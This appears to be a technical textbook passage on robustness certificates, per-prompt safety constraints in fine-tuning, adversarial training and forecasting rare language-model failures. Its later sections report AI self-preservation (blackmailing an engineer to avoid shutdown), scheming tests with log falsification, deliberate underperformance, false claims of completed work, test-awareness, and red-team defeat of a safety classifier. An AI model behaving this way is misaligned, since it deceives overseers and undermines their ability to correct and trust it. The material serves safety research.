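The Gaussian example shows how much easier the weaker constraint can be to satisfy. With a million numbers per input and one training example, the mean score is about 1,000,000. Shifting each number up or down by ½ at random typically moves the score by about 8,000, but an attacker who chooses the direction of each shift can lower it by about 6,300,000. The classifier is therefore robust to nearly all such changes for more than 99.9% of inputs, yet an attacker can fool it on almost every input.

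A bound on the share of harmful changes may be what a developer needs when the changes come from sensor noise or image compression, but it offers little protection against someone who searches for the exceptions. Training against worst-case changes can also help with random ones. In *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of robustness to random changes, adversarially trained networks often withstand these changes better than ordinary networks do, but they lose some accuracy on unchanged images.

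### Certifying one image at a time with randomized smoothing

None of these training methods proves anything about a particular new image. **Randomized smoothing** can, by doing extra work at prediction time. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, give a method that works with any classifier f:

1. Make many copies of the image and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in each copy.
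2. Classify all the copies with f and return the most common answer.
3. Use the counts to find a lower bound p on the probability that f gives this answer on a noisy copy. If p is above one half, certify the answer within the radius

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a Gaussian variable falls with probability p. The radius refers to the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

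The proof rests on how little a small shift can change a cloud of Gaussian noise. Suppose an attacker changes the image by δ, which moves the center of the cloud by the same amount. The worst possible f would give the original answer on exactly one side of a flat boundary, placed so that the shift takes the cloud straight toward the other side. Even then, the probability of the original answer is still at least

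Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z. This stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than R, so the original answer remains the most common. The argument needs no information about how f works or how anyone trained it.

For example, suppose all 1,000 noisy copies get the same answer and σ is 0.25, with brightness measured from 0 to 1. By the rule of three, p is about 99.7% at 95% confidence, and R is about 0.69. If 100,000 copies all get the same answer, R rises only to about 1.00. A larger σ would increase R further, but it also makes the copies harder to classify.

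The certificate means that the smoothed classifier's answer won't change within the radius, but not that the answer is correct. It also doesn't cover f used without the noise. The radius is a Euclidean distance, so the certificate may not cover neighborhoods of other shapes. Changing all 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of 1.74, so a radius of 0.69 doesn't cover every change that the standard test permits. There is also a small chance that the sampled copies were misleading, which the user can reduce by requiring a higher confidence level.

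Within these limits, the guarantee holds for a specific image that was never in the training set. Training still determines how many new images get a correct answer with a useful radius. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5. That percentage is an estimate from held-out images, so it applies only to new images from the same distribution. The certificate for each image holds regardless of which distribution the image came from.

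## Fine-tuning language models with a constraint on every prompt

Most constrained fine-tuning of language models limits only an average over prompts. This is a weaker requirement than a correct answer on every training input, whereas adversarial training imposes a stronger one. Developers often start with a stricter constraint and then settle for the average.

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, are an example. Their method builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a scoring model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model then trains to get high scores. Dai and colleagues train two scoring models. The reward model rates how helpful a response is. The cost model rates how harmful it is, with costs above zero for harmful responses and below zero for harmless ones. They first write down a pointwise constraint:

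maximize average reward subject to cost(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and every response y that the model may give

They consider this too difficult for reinforcement learning and instead require that average cost + d ≤ 0, where a larger d makes the requirement stricter. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) makes the same substitution for a similar reason. A more basic obstacle is that a limit on every response can't hold exactly, because a language model normally gives every possible sequence of words some positive probability. However, a model can exactly satisfy a limit on its probability of refusing each prompt.

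Constraining the average over prompts can already make harmful responses much less common. Dai and colleagues trained a model this way in three rounds and, from the second round on, added prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful responses. On a separate set of evaluation prompts, the share of responses that human raters labeled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%.

### A very safe answer can offset an unsafe one

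*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses two prompts to show how a constraint on average cost can hide harmful responses. The response to the first prompt has a cost of −10, and the response to the second has a cost of +5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets the constraint even though half its responses are harmful. The multiplier on the constraint then shrinks, and training concentrates on helpfulness.

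Requiring a lower average cost can still allow many harmful responses. If no cost is below −20, an average of −10 guarantees only that at most half of the responses are harmful.

Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), the method of Peng and colleagues, instead replaces every negative cost with zero before averaging. The two costs become 0 and 5, and their average of 2.5 exceeds the limit of zero. This average can be zero only if the model has no chance of giving a harmful response. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) averages first and penalizes the result only when it is above zero, so its penalty for the same two prompts is zero. It avoids limits on individual responses because they would require a search for the worst response, but RePO needs no such search.

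RePO splits each training batch into harmless and harmful responses. For harmless responses, training considers only helpfulness. For harmful ones, it maximizes (reward − λ · cost)/(1 + λ). All prompts share the weight λ, which never decreases and cannot exceed a fixed maximum. Once λ reaches that maximum, RePO penalizes each unit of violation by a fixed amount, as the capped multipliers do in the one-parameter problem. Even a perfect solution may then leave some violations.

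One experiment started with a model whose average cost was already below the limit, even though nearly half of its responses were harmful. Training with the average constraint did not make the model safer, but RePO reduced the number of harmful responses. The following results are for test prompts.

| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Harmless according to the cost model | Harmless according to GPT-4 |
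|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Instruction tuning only | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

The average constraint carried over to new prompts easily. For Llama, Safe RLHF kept the average cost almost seven points below the limit, but 23% of the responses still had a cost above zero, compared with about 9% for RePO. Part of that improvement may come from RePO's lower average cost, which Safe RLHF might have matched with a stricter limit. The Alpaca models are more informative because their average costs are close, and RePO had fewer than half as many violations. However, Peng and colleagues appear to have used an Alpaca model that the Safe RLHF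 developers had released, so the two models may differ in more than the constraint.

### Two refusal limits and a multiplier for each prompt

In *Every Sample Counts*, Hounie and colleagues do without a cost model in training. In the refusal problem described earlier, they set one limit for unsafe prompts and another for safe ones. For numerical stability, both limits apply to the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word) of a standard refusal:

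(1/L) log P(refusal | unsafe prompt) ≥ a

(1/L) log P(refusal | safe prompt) ≤ b

L is the number of tokens in the refusal. One setting they tried was a = −0.24 and b = −2, which requires the refusal's tokens to have a typical probability of at least 79% on unsafe prompts and at most 14% on safe ones. A ten-token refusal must then have a probability of at least 9% after an unsafe prompt and at most about one in 500 million after a safe one. The 9% applies to one exact wording, and the model can refuse in many other ways, so its total chance of refusing can be much higher.

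Each prompt has its own multiplier. Because neural networks can have a duality gap, Hounie and colleagues use an **augmented Lagrangian**, which adds a squared term to the usual one. If vᵢ is the amount by which example i exceeds its limit, its term in the training loss is

λᵢvᵢ + αvᵢ² when vᵢ ≥ −λᵢ/(2α), and −λᵢ²/(4α) otherwise

The second case stops the squared term from penalizing examples that are far below their limits.

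The earlier choice between models A and B shows why this helps. The ordinary Lagrangian gave a lower bound of only 0.5, while the true optimum is 1. With λ = 0 and α = 2, model A, which exceeds the limit by 1, scores 0 + 2 = 2. Model B, which meets the limit, scores 1, so training chooses B and the bound equals the true optimum. In general, α has to be large enough, and nobody knows the required value in advance. On a search task, results hardly changed when Hounie and colleagues varied α from 1 to 1,000.

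Much of the effect may come from the squared penalty on each prompt, and less from the multipliers. In training, an example that exceeds its limit by vᵢ gets a weight of λᵢ + 2αvᵢ, where λᵢ is its multiplier. In the safety runs, α was 1,000 and the step size for the multipliers was 1. A prompt that exceeds its limit by 0.01 therefore gets a weight of 20 from the squared term immediately, while its multiplier grows by only 0.01 in each of the ten passes through the data.

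Some limits may be impossible to meet, or meeting them may worsen the objective too much. The learned relaxation therefore lets training choose how much to loosen each prompt's limit, with a penalty of β times the average squared slack. Ramirez and colleagues also used a quadratic penalty for image classifiers. Training doesn't have to store the slack, because substituting its best value leaves an ordinary augmented Lagrangian with smaller multipliers and with α replaced by αβ/(α + β). With α = 1,000 and β = 20, the coefficient on the squared penalty drops from 1,000 to about 19.6, so β in effect sets how strictly training enforces the limits.

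### Violations in the worst 5% of test inputs

Hounie and colleagues tested the method on two other tasks. In re-ranking, a model orders ten passages by how well they answer a query. The correct passage must score higher than each of the nine others by a set margin, and the objective is to favor short passages. In function calling, the model decides whether to answer directly, use a tool, ask a follow-up question or say that it lacks the right tool. The correct choice must have at least a minimum probability, and each wrong one must stay below a maximum.

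The table gives the average objective and the constraint's CVaR, which is its average over the worst 5% of test inputs. Lower is better for both.

| Task | CVaR, average constraint | CVaR, pointwise constraint | Objective, average constraint | Objective, pointwise constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-ranking | 120 | 2.4 | 42 | 8.2 |
| Function calling | 18 | 9.4 | 7 | 7.5 |
| Safety | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.19 |

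Pointwise training shortened the tail on all three tasks. A fixed penalty gave CVaRs of 105, 16 and 0.32, close to those of the average constraint. For re-ranking, neither larger penalties nor tighter average limits removed the largest violations. Hounie and colleagues also describe the pointwise objective as better on all three tasks, but for function calling it was worse by less than the variation between runs.

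The fiftyfold difference in re-ranking exaggerates the practical benefit because the two kinds of model produced scores on very different scales. The models trained with average constraints had limits of 50 to 100 and cleared them by 59 to 155 points on typical comparisons, while the pointwise models had limits of 1 or 3 and cleared them by about 2 to 4. Multiplying every score by 20 would make a wrong ordering look 20 times worse without changing the order of the passages.

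The rankings allow a fairer comparison. Pointwise training put the correct passage in the top three for 88–90% of queries, compared with 62–81% for training with the average constraint. Pointwise training came close to the 91% that Hounie and colleagues got from a model trained only for relevance, and its top three passages were shorter.

For function calling with a small Llama model, the pointwise constraint mainly made performance more even across request types. The F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, rose from 60% to 77% on requests that needed a follow-up question but fell from 87% to 79% on requests that no available tool could handle. CPO, a preference-tuning method, had a slightly higher average F1 score on this model but did worse than pointwise training on a second model.

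### What the safety results show

For the safety task, Hounie and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. They measured refusals on held-out prompts from BeaverTails, a collection of prompts and responses that people have labeled for harm. They also used a version of the cost model from Safe RLHF to judge responses to prompts from another collection, PKU-SafeRLHF. They measured helpfulness as the win rate against the starting model on AlpacaEval, a test of ordinary instructions, so 50% means no change.

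| Training | Refusals | Harmless responses | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.0% | 29.9% | 50.0% |
| Average constraint, a = −0.32 | 39.7% | 56.8% | 49.6% |
| Average constraint, a = −0.28 | 70.0% | 88.0% | 44.2% |
| Average constraint, a = −0.24 | 100.0% | 96.4% | 41.2% |
| Pointwise constraint | 99.8% | 96.6% | 45.0% |
| Relaxed, β = 20 | 73.0% | 76.6% | 46.8% |
| Relaxed, β = 10 | 49.3% | 61.2% | 48.4% |
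| Relaxed, β = 5 | 21.0% | 45.8% | 49.9% |

The pointwise constraint and the tightest average constraint are equally safe on these measures. With 600 held-out prompts, the difference between 99.8% and 100% is a single prompt. The 0.2-point difference in harmless responses is far too small for the cost model to detect reliably, since Dai and colleagues found that it classified only about 86% of responses correctly.

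The gain from the pointwise constraint is in helpfulness. The pointwise model lost 5 points of AlpacaEval win rate, while the average-constrained model lost 8.8. AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, so chance could account for a good part of the 3.8-point difference. The direction makes sense, though, because training with one shared multiplier can only bring the hardest prompts up to the required level by pushing every prompt harder, including those the model already refuses.

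Pointwise training may also be more dependable. Hounie and colleagues report that, over repeated runs, it produced 96% harmless responses on average, with a spread of 2 points. The tight average constraint produced 78%, with a spread of 30 points. These averages are hard to reconcile with the single result of 96.4%. It seems that an average constraint can work as well as pointwise training in a good run but sometimes fails badly.

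The relaxed versions don't clearly beat average constraints. With β = 20, the model was more helpful and refused slightly more often than with the middle average constraint, but only 76.6% of its responses were harmless, compared with 88.0% under the average constraint. At the lenient end, the loosest average constraint produced almost twice as many refusals as β = 5, with nearly the same win rate.

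Hounie and colleagues give no bound on how often or how badly the constraint fails on new prompts. Standard bounds would not help, because fine-tuning adjusted about 67 million added parameters on only 12,000 unsafe prompts. At 16 bits per parameter, the bound for finite classes is about 62,000, and a failure rate cannot exceed 1. The held-out prompts give a much tighter bound: the constraint failed on one of 600, which puts the failure rate below about 0.8% with 95% confidence, provided that the prompts are independent and were not used to choose the settings.

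### When only the training losses improved

Hounie and colleagues had earlier used the same method to train a Llama model on a different dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF-30k. Pointwise constraints clearly changed the distribution of losses on the training examples but barely changed it on the test examples.

They then built a new training set from BeaverTails, keeping only examples that more than two people had labeled and on which all the labels agreed. From these they took 4,200 examples in each of the three most common categories (violence, financial crime and theft, and privacy violations) and held out 200 from each category. The successful safety results come from this set.

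Cleaner labels are a plausible reason for the improvement, since wrong labels do the most damage when training focuses on hard examples. But the new data also covered fewer kinds of harm, which makes the test prompts more similar to the training prompts. After the failed experiment, Hounie and colleagues also switched from tracking the likelihood of unsafe responses, which differ from prompt to prompt, to tracking the likelihood of a standard refusal, which can be the same for every unsafe prompt. A model can learn one shared response more easily than it can learn to avoid thousands of unrelated ones. Without an experiment that changes one of these factors at a time, we can't tell which mattered most.

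Hounie and colleagues chose the second dataset after seeing poor test results on the first. Their 99.8% result therefore shows that prompt-level constraints can carry over under favorable conditions, but not how often they will on whatever dataset a developer has.

A second failure involved preference pairs derived from the Orca dataset. The constraint was on how much more likely the model made the preferred response than the rejected one. Pointwise training ranked 5% more of the training pairs correctly than SimPO, a standard preference-tuning method, but the two methods ranked the same number of test pairs correctly.

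Here the test distribution changed without affecting accuracy. Suppose the model's log-likelihood margin in favor of the preferred response rises from −3 to −1 on one pair and falls from 6 to 4 on another. The worst violation is now much smaller, but the model still ranks the first pair incorrectly and the second correctly.

### Meeting the limit without getting the desired behavior

The constraint in training is usually a measurable stand-in for what developers want, so it can hold on every new prompt while the desired behavior fails on some of them. The Orca result illustrates this problem, which no generalization theorem addresses.

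After RePO training, Alpaca-7B gave 14 times fewer harmful responses according to the cost model used in training, but only 2.7 times fewer according to GPT-4, which still rated 28% of the responses unsafe. GPT-4 rated responses to mostly different prompts, so the prompts may explain some of the discrepancy. But a model trained to satisfy a cost model will also tend to exploit that cost model's mistakes. If the cost model gives a harmful response a cost below zero, the constraint does nothing to discourage that response, and adding more prompts with the same cost model won't help.

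Refusals are also a surrogate for harmlessness. Hounie and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if it began with one of a few set phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". A response could open with an apology and then give the harmful information. A response could also be harmless without starting with one of these phrases. None of the starting model's responses counted as refusals, but 29.9% were harmless.

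Developers can reduce this problem by choosing a constraint closer to the behavior they want and by using a different judge for testing than for training. Better human labels would also help, but human raters sometimes disagree. In the Safe RLHF project, they agreed on safety about 67% of the time.

### Limiting how many prompts get worse

Several methods from 2026 set a limit that is stricter than one on the average but looser than one on every prompt. In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) study fine-tuning on a new task, which can undo a model's earlier safety training. For each of 5,000 safety examples, they measure how much the loss on the safe answer has increased since fine-tuning began. They allow an increase of more than 0.1 on at most 5% of the examples.

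A count of violations changes in jumps and so gives gradient descent nothing to follow. Entesari and Fazlyab therefore replace each example's count of 0 or 1 with a quantity that is never smaller:

max(1 + 10(Δ − 0.1), 0)

With these settings, the expression simplifies to 10 · max(Δ, 0). Limiting its average to 5% therefore limits the average increase in loss to 0.005, with decreases counted as zero so that improvements on some examples can't offset increases on others. RePO uses the same idea. By Markov's inequality, the loss can rise by more than 0.1 on at most 5% of the examples.

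Individual violations can still be extremely large. The total increase across 5,000 examples may be as high as 25. If all of it falls on one example, the safe answer to that prompt becomes about 72 billion times less likely.

Entesari and Fazlyab's method leaves an ordinary fine-tuning step unchanged if it respects the constraint, and otherwise makes the smallest correction needed to respect it. They tested the method by replacing half of the 1,000 fine-tuning examples with harmful ones, and report that it consistently outperformed earlier defenses on three models and three tasks. But training estimates the constraint from small batches, and a batch of ten gives little information about a 5% violation rate. Training is guaranteed to stay within the limit only with exact calculations on the whole safety set, and even then the guarantee covers only the examples in that set.

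Other methods give more weight to the tail of the cost distribution but don't set a limit for each prompt. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) replaces the limit on average cost with a comparison of whole cost distributions. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single model and lets users adjust afterward how strongly it avoids bad outcomes. It also describes earlier work that used CVaR to reduce rare but severe toxic responses.

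Some of the newest theory still constrains an average rather than each prompt. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) guarantees with high probability that every version of the model used during training meets the safety constraints, but each constraint limits an expected cost.

### Testing the trained model before accepting it

Developers who want a statistical guarantee can hold back some prompts and reject any model that fails on them. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, turn this into a complete procedure:

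1. Split the prompts into a training set and a safety test set.
2. Train a model with a deliberately strict constraint, which adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the average cost. This makes the model more likely to pass the test.
3. Generate responses to the m test prompts, and calculate an upper confidence limit on the expected cost: average + t · (standard deviation)/√m, where t depends on the chosen confidence level.
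4. Return the model if this limit is at or below the permitted cost. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found".

With confidence 1 − δ, the procedure does not return a model whose expected cost is too high. The proof doesn't depend on the model's size or how training went, because the test prompts are fresh. It assumes that the average test cost is normally distributed, which is usually a good approximation for large samples.

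In 30 trials with δ = 10%, the procedure never returned an unsafe model. Thirty independent successes would put the failure rate below 9.5% with 95% confidence, just enough to support the claimed 10% limit. However, Chittepu and colleagues resampled the same data for each trial, so the trials were not fully independent. Every trained model also passed the safety test, so the experiment did not show whether the test would reject an unsafe one. In a separate comparison with one run per setting, Safe RLHF missed the two strictest of five cost limits, while the new procedure met all five.

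The guarantee applies to the expected cost, not to the cost of each response. Suppose half of a model's responses have a cost of −10 and the other half a cost of +5, as in the two-prompt example. On 1,000 test prompts, the average cost would be about −2.5, with a standard deviation of about 7.5. The 90% upper confidence limit on the expected cost would then be about −2.2, so the model would pass comfortably even though half of its responses are harmful.

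The test would be more relevant to a pointwise constraint if developers recorded only whether each response breaks the limit and then bounded the violation probability. If they found no violations on 4,000 test prompts, the size of the safety test set in one of the experiments, they could say with 95% confidence that this probability is below about 0.075%. They would have to use the rule of three or another exact method, because the formula in step 3 fails when there are no violations.

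Even this guarantee would depend on the cost model's judgments. It would also require prompts in deployment to follow the same distribution as the test prompts, an assumption Chittepu and colleagues also make.

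## Language models trained against a rare failure and then given unfamiliar inputs

A safety test on fresh prompts covers only prompts similar to those in the test. Deployed models also get kinds of requests that the developers never collected, and some users search for requests that make the model fail. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), from the AI safety laboratory Redwood Research, describes an early attempt to make a language model reliable under these conditions. The goal was a system that would continue stories without ever describing an injury to a character.

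### Redwood's injury classifier

A generator trained on fan fiction read three sentences of a story and proposed a fourth. A classifier then scored the proposed sentence for injury. If the score was above a threshold, the system discarded the sentence and tried again. A failure was an injury that the classifier let through.

Ziegler and colleagues could set the threshold very strictly, at about 0.2%. The classifier then rejected about a quarter of harmless snippets, but readers hardly noticed any loss of quality in the stories.

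They trained a first classifier on about 166,000 labeled snippets and then ran three rounds of adversarial training. In each round, they collected snippets intended to describe an injury that the current classifier would miss, and added them to the training data. Contractors wrote about 1,500 by hand, a language model paraphrased these into about 12,500 more, and contractors wrote another 4,900 with an editing tool that suggested changes.

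| Measure | First classifier | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed in randomly generated snippets | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

The random test was too small to detect an improvement. Contractors labeled 100,033 snippets to find the 2,447 injuries. The final classifier missed two of them, but a classifier with half or twice its true miss rate could easily have missed two as well. The final classifier accepted about 74,000 snippets, so roughly one accepted snippet in 37,000 contained an injury.

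The search times changed, but a person looking for a failure still found one in less than an hour. The earlier classifiers failed nearly as often on the inputs that contractors had found to defeat the final one, so most of these failures were old weaknesses that the training had missed.

The researchers later judged that the project had fallen well short of its goal and that their first announcement had been too positive. One of them needed only about 40 minutes to write a passage with a gruesome death that the classifier scored at 0.10%, below the threshold. They didn't consider the project proof that adversarial training can't work, because they saw several faults in how they had run it:

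- The classifier never fit the adversarial examples. At an ordinary cutoff of 50%, it rated more than 99% of the held-out snippets written with the tool as harmless, although about two thirds contained injuries.
- Contractors had instructions to push the score as low as possible, so they mostly wrote borderline cases. The training data contained few blatant injuries.
- The team updated the classifier only once during the last round, which let contractors reuse the same tactics. The classifier may simply have learned to recognize the style of their examples.

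The first fault means the project did not cleanly test whether satisfying the constraint on the training set carries over to new inputs, since the classifier probably never satisfied it on its adversarial training examples. The last fault also casts doubt on the search times, because a classifier that recognizes one group's style will slow that group's search without being any safer on other inputs.

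### Training on scenarios close to the test

Anthropic has since come closer to zero failures on a test and was able to check what happened outside that test. Its test scenarios give an AI agent a goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as blackmailing an engineer who plans to shut the agent down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of data and measured how often it misbehaved in these scenarios.

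| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which it also explains its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on similar scenarios did not reduce misbehavior in a separate automated audit that covered a broader range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it removes a warning sign without removing much of the underlying problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model with different safety training.

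The advice data looked much less like the test, since the user faces the dilemma and the model only comments on it. Yet a fraction as much of it worked as well on the test, and it gave the best overall result on the audit. Kutasov and colleagues think this is because the responses explain why an action is right. When they left out the step in which a model rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's written principles, misbehavior on the test was 19% instead of about 1%.

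Training on data unlike the test does not always help. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) compares three copies of a model. One trained on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well, another on documents about systems that behave badly, and the third on neither. All three then received the same reasoning training and no safety training. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the first copy did best and the second worst. In more realistic conversations, the first two scored about the same, and when the models acted as agents, the three did not differ significantly.

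Earlier training can also change what a model learns from a fixed set of examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on different documents about their intended values, then fine-tuned them identically. They found that the models could end up with different values.

Developers may be able to estimate which prompts fine-tuning will affect least. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) compared a model's activations on test prompts with its activations on the fine-tuning prompts, before fine-tuning. The farther a test prompt was from the fine-tuning data, the less fine-tuning changed the model's behavior on it. The experiment used harmful fine-tuning, but if safety training works the same way, it would have the least effect on the least familiar requests, which would fit Anthropic's audit results.

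A test can also miss whole categories of failure. A year after the blackmail findings, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) described four other failures in leading models, including sabotaged code and help with fraud. A perfect score on the blackmail scenarios would not have ruled these out.

### Anti-scheming training and models that recognize tests

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, studied scheming, a harder kind of failure in which a model secretly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Deliberative alignment trains a model to reason about written rules before it acts.

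The tests check for covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, in widely different settings. In one, the model can falsify a log to avoid a penalty. In another, it learns that its developers will remove some of its abilities if it scores high on a set of questions, which gives it a reason to answer badly. A third assigns an impossible programming task and checks whether the model claims to have completed it.

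The results are hard to interpret because OpenAI's model o3 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that a situation looked like a test of alignment, and this affected how often it misbehaved. A low failure rate after anti-scheming training could therefore mean that the model has learned to avoid covert actions in general, or only when an input looks like a test. In the second case, there is a distribution shift between testing and deployment because the tests contain a cue that deployment lacks. Adding more tests with the same cue would not show how the model behaves without it.

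A follow-up, OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), traced this habit through o3's training. During reinforcement learning on general abilities, before any safety training, the share of alignment tests in which the model mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. The paper also tracked metagaming, a broader category covering any reasoning about grading or oversight that goes beyond the scenario itself.

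Between the end of that stage and o3's release, a period that included safety training, misbehavior on the log test fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for the intended reasons or had stopped putting its thoughts about oversight into words. On the test that rewards deliberate underperformance, both rates rose over the same period, misbehavior from 1.7% to 10.8% and metagaming from 23.5% to 54.5%.

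These figures come from o3's ordinary training, so they do not measure the effect of anti-scheming training. But they show that a drop from 95% to below 1% on one test can coincide with an increase on another. The drop also has more than one possible explanation.

### Rare failures at deployment scale

If the violation probability is one in 100,000, a billion queries will produce about 10,000 violations. By the rule of three, developers would need about 300,000 independent tests without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that. Redwood's final classifier failed on about one accepted snippet in 37,000. At that rate, a billion accepted snippets would include roughly 27,000 that describe injuries.

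A small share of unfamiliar queries can cause more violations than all the others combined. Suppose that one query in a thousand is of a kind the tests didn't cover, and that the model fails on 5% of these. They add 50,000 violations per billion queries, five times as many as the original rate produces. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that such shifts in the inputs can make catastrophic failures much more common, whether they happen by accident or because someone is trying to break the model.

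A model can also have a small chance of failing on each of many queries. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random samples per request, it answered 74% of them harmfully at least once. For Olmo-3-7B, the most cautious of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

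Drawing 10,000 samples for every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They take answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and correct for how much more likely that version makes them:

estimated probability = (1/k) Σ [ P_model(answer) / P_unsafe(answer) ] · h(answer)

Here k is the number of sampled answers, and h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. A harmful answer that is 1,000 times more likely in the unsafe version therefore counts as a thousandth of a failure. The method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but it requires access to the model's weights and depends on another model to judge harm.

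Angell and colleagues also found that paraphrases not written to defeat any safeguard could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A limit that holds on one wording of a request may therefore fail badly on another. Adversarial training for images could define the permitted changes by a radius, but nobody has an equally simple definition of all requests with the same meaning.

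### Forecasting the worst query

Since developers can't test billions of queries, Jones and colleagues extrapolate from a small sample. They call the chance that a query produces the unwanted behavior its elicitation probability, p. Their forecast uses extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample:

1. Estimate p for every test query.
2. Convert each p into a score, s = −ln(−ln p), which is higher for more dangerous queries.
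3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln(share of queries that score above s) = a·s + b.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, and convert the score at that point back into a probability. This is the forecast for the worst of n queries.

The straight line depends on an assumption about the tail. Under fairly general conditions, the extremes of a large sample follow one of three distributions. Jones and colleagues use the Gumbel distribution, for which this relationship is approximately linear.

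For example, suppose the worst query in a hundred has a p of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in a thousand has a p of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and the line implies that it shrinks by another third with every further tenfold increase in n. The forecast for p is then about 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 queries and 1.7% for the worst of 100,000, so a behavior that almost never appeared in testing would become fairly easy to get from at least one query.

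Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. In most experiments they measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes little compute but misses other harmful answers. Their forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true highest probability 86% of the time. Across all sample sizes and models, 72% of forecasts were that close.

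The average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of forecasts were off by at most one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by more than three on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

In their forecast, Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. They did not study what happens when the distributions differ, and they point out that attackers may adapt their queries to the model. They also extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, whereas going from a thousand test queries to a billion would require six.

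Angell and colleagues replaced the single harmful answer with their estimate of the probability of any harmful answer. They estimated risk on 30% of a collection of requests and accurately predicted the worst cases among the other 70%. However, the collection contained 25 paraphrases of each request and was split at random, so nearly every request in the 70% probably had another version in the 30%. The experiment therefore did not test requests on new subjects.

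### Testing on real conversations

Developers can make test queries resemble deployment by reusing real ones. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took users' conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, removed identifying details, and had a new model write the next response. A grading model then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehavior. The team used these counts to forecast how often each kind would occur, and compared the forecasts with the actual rates after release.

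For misbehaviors whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual test of difficult prompts covers only some of these categories, and on those the simulation was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the usual test. But many rates hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and the simulation's predictions for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate overall than assuming every rate would stay the same.

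The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was in how often the model would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2. Most of this error came from differences between the simulated software and the real product. Without such differences, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5, so changes in what users asked mattered less.

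Forecasts made from older conversations, taken from a public collection from 2023 and 2024, were less accurate. They were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent conversations. The shift between the two sets is fairly mild, since both consist of ordinary chats with OpenAI models. Williams and colleagues caution that their results provide little evidence about what happens when a new model gains very different abilities or tools.

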